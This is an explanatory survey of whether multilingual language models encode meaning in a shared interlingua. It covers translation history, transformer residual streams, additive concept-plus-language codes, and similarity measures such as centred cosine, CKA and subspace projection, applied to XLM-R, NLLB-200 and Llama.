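# Do Multilingual Language Models Share One Internal Code Across Languages?

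## What an interlingua would be, and the rival accounts

A multilingual language model is a neural network that learns from text in many languages and can then read and write all of them. English usually makes up most of the training text, yet the models answer questions and follow instructions in dozens of other languages. One explanation is that the model converts text in any language into a single internal code for meaning, works on that code, and turns the result back into words. Translation engineers call such a code an interlingua. There are three rival explanations. The shared code may be a hidden form of English. Each language may have its own copy of every concept, with links between the copies. Or the languages may only appear to share a code because of surface similarities, such as common spellings and similar grammar.

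If languages share one code, interpretability findings from English may also hold in other languages. So may safety probes developed in English, which are small classifiers used to detect signs of, say, deception in a model's internal activity. Otherwise, researchers would have to check the findings and probes separately in each language.

### Translation through a common code

The idea and its vocabulary long predate neural networks. In *Machine Translation*, a history of the field, Hutchins (1995) sorts the classical systems into three designs. A direct system translates one language into one other, say Russian into English, and analyses the Russian only as far as needed to choose and order the English words. A transfer system works in three stages. It turns the Russian sentence into an abstract structure still specific to Russian, converts this into the corresponding English structure,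 and generates English text from that. An interlingual system has only two stages. An analyser turns the source text into a representation common to several languages, and a generator produces the target text from it. The same Russian analyser can therefore be used for English or Japanese output.

The usual argument for the third design is that it needs fewer components when there are many languages. Translating each of n languages into all the others takes n(n − 1) direct systems. With an interlingua, it takes one analyser and one generator per language, or 2n components. Both counts are 6 for three languages, but for a hundred they are 9,900 and 200. Transfer systems save less because they can reuse analysers and generators across language pairs but need a separate transfer stage for each pair. Tucker and Nirenburg (1984), in *Machine Translation*, put the number of transfer blocks on the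 order of n², and they describe an interlingua as what remains when the transfer block shrinks to nothing.

The saving moves the work of the pairwise translators into the interlingua itself. The English word "fast", for example, can mean rapid or motionless. A direct translator can leave that ambiguity in place if the target language has a word with the same two meanings, but an interlingual analyser must resolve it because the target could be any language. The interlingua must also represent every distinction that any of its languages requires. Russian verbs mark aspect (roughly, whether an action is complete), while English verbs often leave it to context, so an interlingua for both must specify aspect even when the source is English. Each new language can add more distinctions.

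Hutchins (1997) traces the idea of a universal code to the "universal characters" of the seventeenth century, the best known of which is John Wilkins's 1668 scheme for the Royal Society. The modern version dates from *Translation*, a memorandum that Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation circulated in July 1949. Weaver (1949) compared speakers of different languages to people in tall closed towers who shout to one another and can barely be heard. The towers share an open basement. He suggested that the way to translate from Chinese to Arabic might be to go down to a universal language, not yet discovered, and then come up in the other tower.

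The same memorandum holds a rather different idea. In a letter of 1947 to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, Weaver had written that when he looked at a Russian article he told himself it was "really written in English" and only coded in strange symbols. Here the basement is gone, and everybody goes to the English tower. (Wiener was not encouraging about either. He replied that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for any mechanical scheme to be very hopeful.)

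Tucker and Nirenburg insisted on this difference. They considered a system for seven languages in which every text is translated through Greek, the pivot. This design needs about as few routes as an interlingua would, but they declined to call it one because each of the twelve routes into or out of Greek is a complete translation system, with analysis, transfer and generation. A pivot also introduces its own ambiguities and gaps, so the distinction matters in practice.

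Nobody built a general interlingua by hand. Tucker and Nirenburg report that the early projects in Texas and Grenoble treated grammatical structure as universal but kept a bilingual dictionary for the words, so the source and target languages were never fully separate. Later projects borrowed from artificial intelligence and represented meaning with a small set of semantic primitives. One of them translated cooking recipes from French into Arabic, and its designers could list all the actions that recipes involve.

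### The word returns with neural networks

Johnson, Schuster and colleagues revived the term in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). Google then supported over 100 languages, and a separate neural model for each pair would have required roughly 100² models. Johnson and colleagues instead trained one model on many pairs at once, with all languages sharing the whole network. They changed only the input, adding a token at the start of each sentence to name the target language.

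The model could translate between languages that it had never seen paired. When trained only from Portuguese to English and from English to Spanish, it produced usable Spanish from Portuguese, with a BLEU score of 21.62. BLEU measures, on a scale to 100, how closely the word sequences of a translation match those of a human one. A model trained in both directions on both pairs scored 24.75, even though the added directions, English to Portuguese and Spanish to English, are the reverse of those the task needs. Johnson and colleagues took this gain as a sign that the network had learned "a form of interlingua". Translating explicitly through English still worked considerably better, scoring 30.91. The gap was wider for Spanish to Japanese, where direct translation scored 9.14 and translation through English scored 18.00.

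They also examined the internal vectors of a model trained on English–Japanese and English–Korean translation. They took 74 sentences that existed in all three languages, had the model translate each version into the other two, and recorded the vectors at every step, 9,978 in all. They then projected these vectors into three dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together. The points clustered by sentence, and a close-up of one cluster showed points from all three source languages. This picture, published under the heading "Evidence for an Interlingua", did much to revive the word.

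The clusters are weaker evidence than the heading suggests, because all of that model's training pairs had English on one side, and a code that was in effect English would have produced the same clusters. In the Portuguese–Spanish model, a large share of the untrained translations lay in a separate region. The further such a translation lay from its trained counterpart, the worse its BLEU score tended to be (a correlation of −0.42). The sharing was therefore partial and was correlated with translation quality, but the correlation doesn't show whether translation depended on it.

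Current language models are a purer case for this question, because nobody designs them as translators and most of their training text is not parallel text (the same content in two languages). *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) applies the old term "interlingua" to the way general-purpose language models translate.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, and a few parts of that design are enough to follow the experiments.

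A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary shared by all the languages. For example, "nuage", French for cloud, may begin with the token "nu", which may also appear in unrelated words in other languages. An embedding layer then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, each vector has 1,024 entries; in large chat models, it has several thousand.

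This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector that each token position carries through the network. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write the step as

h(i, j) = h(i, j−1) + f_j( h(1, j−1), …, h(i, j−1) )

where h(i, j) is the vector at token position i after layer j. Layer j takes the vectors that the previous layer left at positions 1 to i, computes something from them, and adds the result to what already stood at position i. The function f_j has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions: each head computes how much weight to give to each earlier token and copies over a weighted mixture of what it finds there. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the output layer converts the vector into a score for every token in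 the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

That describes a decoder-only model, the kind behind today's chatbots. In an encoder, such as the first half of a translation model, each position can also draw on the tokens to its right. Instead of predicting the next token, an encoder produces vectors for another component to use.

The formula implies that layer j has access only to what layer j−1 left in the residual stream. The stream therefore has to carry anything the last layers need through every layer before them, at one position or another.

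A "representation" here is a model's vector for a token at a given layer. A vector with n entries is a point in an n-dimensional space, and a subspace is a set of directions within that space. In a room, for example, the floor is a two-dimensional subspace of a three-dimensional space, and the vertical is its orthogonal complement. A lamp can move across the floor without changing height, or move up and down without changing its position relative to the floor plan. Much of the debate about multilingual models is about whether meaning and language can vary independently in the same way.

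### The four accounts and what they forbid

According to the *interlingua account*, a model encodes the same meaning in the same way whatever the language, and its later computation uses this common code. The middle layers would represent "cat" and the French "chat" as one concept, and one set of mechanisms would process it. If the account is right, no mechanism serves only a particular pair of languages. Researchers should also be able to replace the concept part of a French sentence's representation with the equivalent part from an English sentence, and the model should continue in French without disruption.

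According to the *pivot account*, the common code is in effect the dominant training language, usually English. The model would then do internally what Google's engineers did when they translated Portuguese into Spanish through English. Dumas and colleagues cite earlier work that gives this account some support. When the middle layers were decoded as though they were the last, they produced English words before words of the target language. If the pivot account is right, the middle layers should be closer to English than to any other language, and in a model trained mostly on Chinese they should be closest to Chinese. The model should also be worse at preserving distinctions that English does not make. French has "tu" and "vous" and Spanish has "tú" and "usted", but English has only "you", so a model that translated French into Spanish strictly through English words would have to guess which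 Spanish form to use.

A looser pivot account is harder to define precisely. Perhaps the model never goes through English words, but its concepts divide up meaning much as English does, because it learned most of them from English text. This account differs from the interlingua account only in degree.

In the *separate-subspace account*, each language has its own copy of the concepts, in its own directions, and further computation links the copies. This is the transfer design of the old translation systems. (Psychologists have long had the same debate about whether bilingual people have a single conceptual store behind two vocabularies or two connected networks.) The links can support translation and let a fact learned in English turn up in French, so the account is compatible with both. But the copies should not be interchangeable. The mechanisms that handle French should be unable to use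 the English direction for "cat" until a link has converted it, and deleting the French concept directions should leave the English ones intact.

The counting argument from machine translation gives some reason to doubt this account even without experiments. Separate links between every pair of a hundred languages would take up many parameters, and a network has a fixed number of parameters that could be better used for other things. But linking every language through English would take about as few parameters as an interlingua, so the argument supports the pivot account just as much as the interlingua account.

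The *surface account* attributes similar representations across languages to common tokens, cognates, script, word frequency or similar grammar, rather than to shared meaning. If it is right, "cat" and "chat" should match closely and "dog" and "chien" poorly, because only the first pair has a common ancestor and most of its letters in common. Sharing should also be weaker between languages that have none of these features in common. Comparing languages with different scripts does not fully control for surface overlap. Johnson and colleagues noted that even Korean and Japanese text overlap considerably in tokens, because numbers, dates, names and web addresses often use the same characters.

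Some of the likeness certainly comes from surface features. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, compared the encoder's vectors for the same word across many languages in NLLB-200. International loanwords such as "coffee", "radio" and "internet" reached an average similarity of 0.89, and their spellings overlapped about twice as much as those of ordinary vocabulary. But among basic words in 92 Latin-script languages, spelling accounted for only about 1% of the differences between concepts in how well their vectors agreed. This rules out spelling as a general explanation, at least in this model. However, Mathewson also found that basic nouns agree better than other concrete nouns largely because they are short and break into fewer tokens, which are also surface features. A defender of the surface account can usually name another feature that the last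 experiment didn't control for, so experiments can weaken the account more easily than they can refute it.

The right account may also differ from language to language. *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2025) studied 31 languages and proposed a shared core region, with fragmented regions around it for languages that the model has not brought into the core. In the middle layer of Aya Expanse, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, the core held mostly languages with plenty of training data. Results for English, French and Chinese are therefore weak evidence about languages with little training data.

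### Concept plus language

Dumas and colleagues give the interlingua account a simple mathematical form. Let C be a concept and l a language, and let z(C,l) be the model's representation of that concept in that language. Then

z(C,l) = z(C) + z(l)

where z(C) lies in a subspace U and z(l) in its orthogonal complement. Concept is the position on the floor, and language is the height. To translate, the model changes z(l) and leaves z(C) alone.

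Two predictions follow by subtraction. The difference between "dog" and "cat" is z(dog) − z(cat) in every language, because z(l) cancels. The difference between French and English is z(fr) − z(en) for every concept. So anyone who knows the vectors for English "cat", English "dog" and French "cat" can compute the vector for French "dog".

An entangled code does not separate language from concept, so every change of language also changes how the concept is represented. Dumas and colleagues designed their main experiment to decide between these two possibilities, which they call H1 and H2. The separate-subspace account describes one orderly kind of entanglement.

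A toy example with two concepts, two languages and vectors of four numbers makes the contrast concrete:

| Word | Additive code | Separate copies |
|---|---|---|
| cat_en | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| dog_en | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| cat_fr | (1, 0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| dog_fr | (0, 1, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

In the additive code, the first two numbers give the concept and the last two give the language. The language numbers are deliberately three times as large, because a model need not use most of its space for meaning. With separate copies, the first two numbers represent English concepts and the last two represent French concepts. The step from cat to dog in the additive code is (−1, 1, 0, 0) in both languages. With separate copies, it is (−1, 1, 0, 0) in English and (0, 0, −1, 1) in French, so the two steps change different numbers.

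Real vectors never fit the additive form exactly. Mathewson writes each vector as the sum of a grand mean, a concept part, a language part, and a residual for the misfit. Any set of vectors can be written this way, so how much the equation explains depends on the size of the residual.

In the toy example, variance is measured as the average squared distance from the grand mean. In the additive code, concept accounts for 10% of the variance, language for 90% and the leftover for none. With separate copies, each accounts for exactly one third. The leftover therefore distinguishes the two codes. The concept share alone would be badly misleading, because it is higher for the separate copies, even though the two languages there have no concept directions in common.

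Mathewson made this division for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. With each word entered on its own, concepts took 44.7% of the variance and languages 25.7%, leaving just under 30%, about two thirds the size of the concept part. If the 135 languages had held wholly unrelated copies, the expected leftover would be 134 times as large as the concept part. This rules out fully separate copies in the NLLB-200 encoder, though a substantial part of its code is not additive. The result may not extend to most language models, because NLLB-200 was trained on translation, which directly rewards agreement between languages, and most models get no such reward. Related words in related languages would also increase the concept part.

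### Strong and weak interlinguas

"Interlingua" can mean either of two things. In a *strong interlingua*, the middle layers contain no language information, so the vectors for "cat" and "chat" are identical there. In the toy example, this version would keep only the first two numbers. A *weak interlingua* combines a shared concept code with a language tag, as in the additive equation.

The strong version cannot be literally true of a chatbot that answers French questions in French. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so if no position in some middle layer held any trace of the language, the later layers would have no information about which language to produce. That trace can be small and limited to a few positions. A translation encoder doesn't need to preserve the source language, because a separate token can specify the target language for the decoder. Even so, language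 accounted for a quarter of the variance in Mathewson's bare-word test.

Suppose researchers get a common type of result: they find a subspace in which French text differs from all other text, and damaging it spoils the model's French but not its English. This would not by itself show that the model has separate copies, because the additive code in the table has such a subspace too. It is the fourth number, which is 3 for French words and 0 for English ones. A weak interlingua is compatible with language-specific subspaces as long as they hold only the language and whatever goes with it, such as French spelling or the gender of French nouns. The separate-subspace account requires that these subspaces hold the *concepts*, so that one could tell French "cat" from French "dog" there and nowhere else.

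Measurements on encoders fit the weak version better than the strong one. According to Mathewson's summary, Chang and colleagues (2022) divided the space of the encoder XLM-R into language-sensitive and language-neutral parts. When they removed the low-dimensional language-sensitive part, translations of the same material aligned better. In NLLB-200, Mathewson estimated the effective number of dimensions at about 13 for language and about 39 for concepts. Thirteen dimensions leave room to represent relations between languages as well as label them, but are far too few to hold 135 separate dictionaries.

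### Similar, readable, used

This literature often conflates three questions: whether the representations of different languages are similar, whether an observer can read the concept out of them, and whether the model itself uses the shared part. The toy example shows how the answer can be yes to one question and no to another.

The first measure is similarity, usually scored as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the additive code, English "cat" and English "dog" have a cosine of 0.9, while English "cat" and French "cat" have a cosine of 0.1. The concept code is exactly the same in both languages, but the numbers that encode language are so large that they dominate the cosine, so the model seems to sort its vocabulary by language and hardly by meaning. Low similarity therefore does not refute an interlingua,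 nor does high similarity establish one, as the loanwords showed.

Reading out usually means training a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's vectors. A probe trained to tell cats from dogs in English may learn to subtract the second number from the first, which gives 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". In the additive code, it gives the same answers for the French words without any French training. On separate copies, it gives 0 for both French words, so it fails. But a probe trained on both languages can sort all four words correctly even on separate copies, by adding the first and third numbers and subtracting the second and fourth. This probe works for both languages, although they share no concept directions, because it has learned to combine their separate ones. Distinguishing the two codes therefore requires testing a probe on a language it was not trained on.

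Even that leaves the last question open. Suppose a model has separate copies, and training happens to add a fifth number, 1 for cats and −1 for dogs in both languages, which no later layer uses. This number raises the similarity scores, and a probe trained on English can use it to succeed in French. An observer would correctly report that the model contains a shared concept of "cat", but the model produces its French from the third and fourth numbers and would produce the same words without the fifth.

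Dumas and colleagues object that most of the earlier evidence, such as similarity scores, probes and early decoding of middle layers, describes the representations without showing what depends on them. Testing that requires changing a representation and watching the output. Suppose we add the step from English "cat" to English "dog", (−1, 1, 0, 0), to French "cat". In the additive code the result is (0, 1, 0, 3), which is exactly French "dog", so the model should write "chien". With separate copies the result is (−1, 1, 1, 0). The model should still write "chat", because the third number, which represents French "cat", is still 1.

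## Measuring how similar representations of different languages are

The easiest way to look for an interlingua is to give a model the same content in two languages and compare the resulting vectors. This takes only parallel text and a formula, and much of the early evidence comes from such comparisons. Choosing the formula is difficult because several are in common use, each fails to detect something different, and two of them can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

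### Cosine similarity, centring and retrieval

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. To compare whole sentences, researchers usually average the token vectors first. In the additive code of the toy example, where cat_en is (1, 0, 3, 0) and cat_fr is (1, 0, 0, 3), the cosine was only 0.1 for that pair and 0.9 for cat_en and dog_en, because the language marker outweighs the concept.

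Mean-centring removes the marker. It subtracts from each vector the average vector of its language:

x′ = x − μ_l

The English mean is (0.5, 0.5, 3, 0) and the French mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 3). After subtraction, "cat" is (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) in both languages and "dog" is (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) in both. The cosine between cat_en and cat_fr is now 1, and between cat_en and dog_en it is −1. The −1 is an artefact of having only two words, since any two different vectors lie on opposite sides of their mean, but the 1 is not an artefact. Centring doesn't create agreement where there is none. With separate copies, the centred vectors for "cat" are (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5), and their cosine is still 0.

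Translation retrieval turns the cosine into a test with right and wrong answers. Take n English sentences x_1, …, x_n and their French translations y_1, …, y_n, and for each English sentence find the French one with the highest cosine:

accuracy = (1/n) × the number of i for which cos(x_i, y_j) is highest at j = i

In the additive code, retrieval succeeds without centring. The similarity of cat_en is 0.1 to cat_fr and 0 to dog_fr, so the search returns cat_fr. With separate copies, both similarities are 0 and retrieval is no better than chance. In real models, the language means are not exactly at right angles to the concept directions, so an uncentred search tends to be biased towards certain candidates, and centring can help.

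A model can do well on retrieval without capturing most of a sentence's meaning, though. If a sentence mentions Toyota and 1998, the model can easily match it with its translation from the name and year alone. Sentence length can also help, because long sentences tend to have long translations.

Raw cosines can also mislead because a transformer's vectors tend to crowd into a narrow cone, which makes even unrelated words look similar. Mathewson corrected for this in NLLB-200 by removing the overall mean and the three directions of greatest variance. After the correction, the average similarity across languages ranged from 0.12 for "louse" to 0.91 for "night". Before it, the lowest score was about 0.43.

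A high raw cosine between sentences and their translations can mean little. In *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) compared English sentences with translations into seven languages, using two multilingual models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B. In the middle layers, the cosine was close to 0.9 for every language, including Jinghpaw, a Sino-Tibetan language. Yet when Gemma translated into English, its BLEU score was 35.36 from German and 1.22 from Jinghpaw. Sentences in a language that a model can barely understand may therefore still have a cosine of 0.9 with their English translations. Interpreting such a figure requires knowing the cosine between sentences that are *not* translations of each other.

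### Scores that ignore rotation

Cosine similarity assumes that each position in a vector means the same thing in English as in French. Two other measures don't require this. For both, let the rows of a table X be the centred vectors of n English items, and the rows of Y the centred vectors of their translations, in the same order.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the English numbers and a weighted sum of the French numbers that rise and fall together as closely as possible:

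ρ₁ = max over a, b of corr(Xa, Yb)

It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Because each language has its own weights, a and b, rotating or stretching either language's vectors doesn't change the result. The same freedom can inflate the correlations when there are few items. NLLB-200's vectors have 1,024 entries, so 1,000 sentence pairs would generally reach perfect correlation even with the translations shuffled. A variant called SVCCA reduces the problem by first discarding the directions in which the vectors vary little.

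Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations among the items instead. Let K = XXᵀ hold the product of every English vector with every other, and let L = YYᵀ hold the same for French. Then, in its linear form,

CKA(X, Y) = Σ K_ij L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij² )

With separate copies, K and L are identical. Each matrix has 0.5 where a word is compared with itself and −0.5 where "cat" is compared with "dog", so CKA is 1 even though the two languages share no directions.

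CKA is always 1 for two items, as in that example, so it takes at least three to show what it measures. Suppose English places "cat", "dog" and "car" at 0, 1 and 5 along a line. If French places them at 0, 1 and 5 along a different line, CKA is 1. If French places them at 0, 5 and 1, so that the cat is next to the car, CKA falls to 0.02. A high score therefore means that the two languages arrange concepts similarly. But separately learned representations of the same world should also be arranged similarly, and two unconnected networks, one trained on English and one on French, could score 1. So a higher CKA doesn't necessarily mean that the languages have interchangeable features.

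The table adds a third code, in which French uses the additive layout with the first two numbers swapped, so cat_fr is (0, 1, 0, 3).

| Measure | Additive code | Separate copies | Swapped code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine, cat_en and cat_fr | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw cosine, cat_en and dog_en | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Centred cosine, cat_en and cat_fr | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Retrieval from English to French | correct | a tie | wrong |
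| CKA | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the additive code is an interlingua. Raw cosine makes it look as if the two languages are kept apart, and CKA does not distinguish it from the other two. Centred cosine and retrieval do distinguish the three, provided that researchers have ruled out names, numbers and length as the cause of the match.

### The dispute over multilingual BERT

Researchers took up the question for general-purpose models in 2019, with multilingual BERT, an encoder trained to fill in masked words. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, in *How Multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019), trained it to label names and parts of speech in one language and tested it in another. According to Mathewson, this worked even between languages with quite different grammar. Singh and colleagues took the opposite position in the title of their paper that year, *BERT is Not an Interlingua*. Marinov, Sharma and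 colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, cite it among the studies in which languages occupy their own structured subspaces. Kudugunta and colleagues (2019) applied SVCCA to translation models.

Shifting representations by the language means does much to reconcile the two sides. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) reports that both Pires and colleagues and Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) found parallel sentences easier to retrieve after this shift. This is expected if the code is additive, because the languages then form separate clusters, as Singh's title suggests, and the clusters line up when shifted on top of each other. The findings about clusters and about retrieval can therefore both be correct for the same model, though neither settles how much of the space the languages share.

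### One subspace at many positions

Chang and colleagues studied that question in XLM-R, an encoder trained on 100 languages. They used web text in 88 of them and collected about 262,000 token vectors per language at each layer. For each language, they computed the mean vector and used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the perpendicular directions in which the vectors varied most. They kept enough directions to cover most of the variance, a median of 335 out of 768. The result is an affine subspace, which passes through the language's mean instead of through zero.

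To find out whether the model needs anything outside this subspace, they forced its vectors into it:

Proj_A(x) = V_A V_Aᵀ (x − μ_A) + μ_A

Here μ_A is the mean of language A's representations and the columns of V_A are their main directions. The formula keeps the part of x along those directions and sets the rest to its average. They then ran the rest of the model and measured perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse.

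Projecting language A's representations onto A's own subspace raised perplexity only slightly, while projecting them onto language B's subspace raised it sharply. The second projection also moves the vectors to B's mean, so the sharp rise alone doesn't show that the two languages use different directions. When the projection used B's directions but kept A's mean, perplexity in the middle layers was only moderately higher than with A's own subspace. Most of the apparent separation between the subspaces therefore came from their different means.

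A direct comparison of the subspaces agreed with this. Chang and colleagues measured the distance between the patterns of variance of each pair of languages and expressed it as an equivalent rotation. Spanish and Chinese in layer eight were as far apart as a language's subspace is from itself after a turn of two degrees. From layer six to layer eleven, the average distance corresponded to less than five degrees. (The same distances can also be described as stretching or shrinking every axis by a factor of up to 1.6, which sounds less impressive.)

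This is strong evidence against fully separate copies in XLM-R, because the third projection would badly damage the representations if the copies were separate. In the toy example with separate copies, projecting the English words onto the French direction while keeping the English mean turns both "cat" and "dog" into (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), so they can no longer be told apart. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because even a random subspace with 335 of the 768 directions would preserve about 44% of the squared length of a centred vector.

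The swapped code shows a larger gap in the comparison. Its two languages occupy exactly the same subspace after centring, and the projection does no damage, but "cat" in one language sits where "dog" does in the other. Sharing a subspace therefore doesn't mean that two languages represent the same meaning in the same place. The comparison couldn't show whether they do, because the web text was not parallel.

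Chang and colleagues then pooled words from 61 languages and used linear discriminant analysis to find the directions that best separate nouns, verbs and adjectives. Along these directions, words clustered by part of speech, whatever their language. XLM-R never receives part-of-speech labels, so it must have aligned the categories by itself. A token's position in the text could also be read in the same way across languages, but this is less surprising because the model receives positions as input in the same form for every language. Neither finding shows that the model represents meaning in the same way across languages.

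Other directions separate the languages from one another. Along these, the languages clustered loosely by family in the middle layers and more by script in the early layers and the last layer. The axes computed for layer eight separated the languages in nearly the same way in layers five to nine. XLM-R thus carries language information through its middle layers almost unchanged, in a fairly fixed set of directions, and presumably processes other information in the remaining directions.

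Chang and colleagues also moved vectors from language A to language B by adding μ_B − μ_A. Together with a projection onto B's subspace, this shift raised the share of predicted tokens in B's vocabulary from 10% to 47% and cut the share in A's from 75% to 21%. In the additive toy code, the shift turns cat_en into exactly cat_fr. With separate copies, it turns cat_en into (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is equally close to "chat" and "chien", so the model would write French but not necessarily the right word. The experiment counted tokens in the target language, not correct translations, so it supports both accounts.

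(Mathewson's summary, that translations aligned better without the language-sensitive part, goes beyond these main experiments, which measured perplexity, subspace distance and vocabulary.)

### Splitting off the language component

Subtracting the mean treats each language on its own. A related method uses all the means at once. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Path*, a study of what multilingual models memorise, describe a version that they take from Xie and colleagues (2024). They average a model's sentence vectors for each language over parallel text and put the averages side by side as the columns of a matrix M. From M they extract a language-specific subspace with directions M_s, and project a vector e onto it:

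s = M_s M_sᵀ e

The remainder, e − s, is the candidate for the shared component.

In its simplest form, the extraction subtracts the average column and applies SVD to what is left. For the additive toy code, this gives a single direction, (0, 0, 1, −1) scaled to length 1. Removing it turns both cat_en and cat_fr into (1, 0, 1.5, 1.5), as it should. For separate copies, the direction is (1, 1, −1, −1), also scaled to length 1. After it is removed, cat_en has the same cosine, 1/3, with cat_fr and dog_fr. The calculation always produces a remainder, so one has to test with translations whether that remainder holds any shared meaning.

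Luo and colleagues studied the other half, the language component s. They computed its cosine between languages and found that it agreed best with linguists' measures of language similarity in the final layer. The component also helped explain memorisation. In mGPT-101, the correlation between how much training text a language had and how strongly the model had memorised samples of it was −0.36, and it strengthened to −0.56 when they compared each language only with similar languages. The language component therefore holds relations between languages as well as identifying each one, and these relations are connected with what the model learned.

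Mathewson ran the test on NLLB-200 with translations, dividing the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between the words for one concept in different languages. Shuffling the concept labels gives a ratio of 1.01. The raw vectors of isolated words gave 1.15, barely better than chance. Subtracting one overall mean raised this to 1.76, and subtracting each language's own mean raised it to 2.46. Between languages with different scripts, the centred ratio was slightly higher, at 2.60, so common spelling can't be the cause. As in the toy calculation, language offsets account for nearly all of the apparent lack of a common code in the raw ratio.

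The sentence around a word also affects the measurement. When Mathewson placed each foreign word in the English frame "I saw a … near the river", the raw ratio was already 2.25. The frame accounts for some of that, because its English words add the same information to every vector. Within the frame, average similarity across languages rose from 0.35 in the first encoder layer to 0.86 in the eleventh, then fell to 0.80 in the twelfth and last.

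Mathewson also tested the prediction that the step from one concept to another is the same in every language. For 22 pairs of concepts, such as fire and water, the step in each language had an average cosine of 0.84 with the average step over all languages. However, the average was higher for unrelated pairs such as "stone" and "sleep" (0.86) than for related ones (0.82). The score rises with the distance between two concepts, because small irregularities in each language hardly change the direction between concepts that are far apart. After correcting for this, the steps between related concepts agreed better across languages than those between unrelated ones. The uncorrected figure still supports an additive code, but it would be inflated for any model whose concepts are well spread out.

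### Language information in every layer

Martins and Dunn (October 2026) revived a strong version of the case for separation. Their paper, *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, answers "Everywhere". They averaged the token vectors of parallel sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French at each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model. They used 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament and repeated the test on TED talks. In early, middle and late layers, 98 to 99% of the sentences lay closest to the centre of their own language. They also used a classifier to identify which of about 200 languages a sentence was in. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 in the first layer and never fell below 0.88.

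These results rule out the strong interlingua for this model, because its middle layers contain language information. They are not evidence against the weak one. Martins and Dunn standardised the vectors layer by layer but did not centre each language, and the additive toy code passes both of their tests perfectly. In the toy code, cat_en has a cosine of 0.97 with the English mean and 0.05 with the French mean, and a classifier can identify the language from the last two numbers of the vector alone. Martins and Dunn acknowledge that the same layers may also hold language-neutral concepts. Chang and colleagues had found both kinds of information in XLM-R four years earlier.

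A smaller experiment of theirs is more relevant to the surface account. They collected 70 strings that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana", and put a sentence in one of the two languages before each string. The string's vectors moved towards that language, although its tokens had not changed. So the language component depends on context as well as on the string's own words.

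Their own figures cast doubt on their further conclusion that Llama treats ambiguous strings as more Spanish than Portuguese. In layer eight, 77% of the ambiguous strings were closest to the Portuguese centre. In layer 16, 68% were closest to the French centre, as were 97% of the plainly Portuguese strings. The centres came from parliamentary speeches and the strings from news, and in the last layer this difference in source may well have outweighed the difference between languages.

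Marinov and colleagues studied how the language directions relate to one another. They took eight languages, four Germanic and four Romance, which make 28 pairs, in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each pair they averaged the difference between the output-layer vectors of words and their translations, which gives a direction such as "English to French". They compared directions with an adjusted product,

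⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ′

where Σ is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. The adjustment discounts directions in which all words vary a great deal. In Qwen3-4B, directions with no language in common were nearly at right angles, and the exceptions tended to follow linguistic relatedness. Languages of one family also formed the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron.

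As Marinov and colleagues point out, near-right angles are common in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Simplexes are common too, since almost any four points form a tetrahedron. The vectors also come from the output layer, where French "chat" and English "cat" have to be different, so they can't show whether the middle layers share concepts. The exceptions to the near-right angles are more informative because they show that languages are not independent labels. A change along the Spanish direction, for example, is likely to have some effect on Portuguese.

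### Languages outside the shared region

Most of the languages in these studies are European or have plenty of training text. Of the 88 languages Chang and colleagues studied, 52 were Indo-European, two were African and none was Native American. They warn that this selection may exaggerate how similar representations are across languages.

The 31 languages that Wilie and colleagues studied include 13 with few resources by the classification of the Flores-200 dataset. Six of these are Austronesian (Balinese, Banjar, Javanese, Minangkabau, Sundanese and Tagalog). The others are Irish, Serbian, Sinhala, Telugu, Thai, Urdu and Cantonese. Wilie and colleagues correlated each neuron's activation on sentences in one language with the *same* neuron's activation on the translations, and averaged over all d neurons:

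ANC(l, l′) = (1/d) Σ_i corr( f_i(x), f_i(x′) )

Correlating each neuron's activations in one language with its activations in another is a good way to measure whether the languages share a representation. Correlation subtracts the mean, so constant differences between languages don't affect the score. Because the measure compares each neuron only with itself, separate representations of each language can't score well just by having the same structure.

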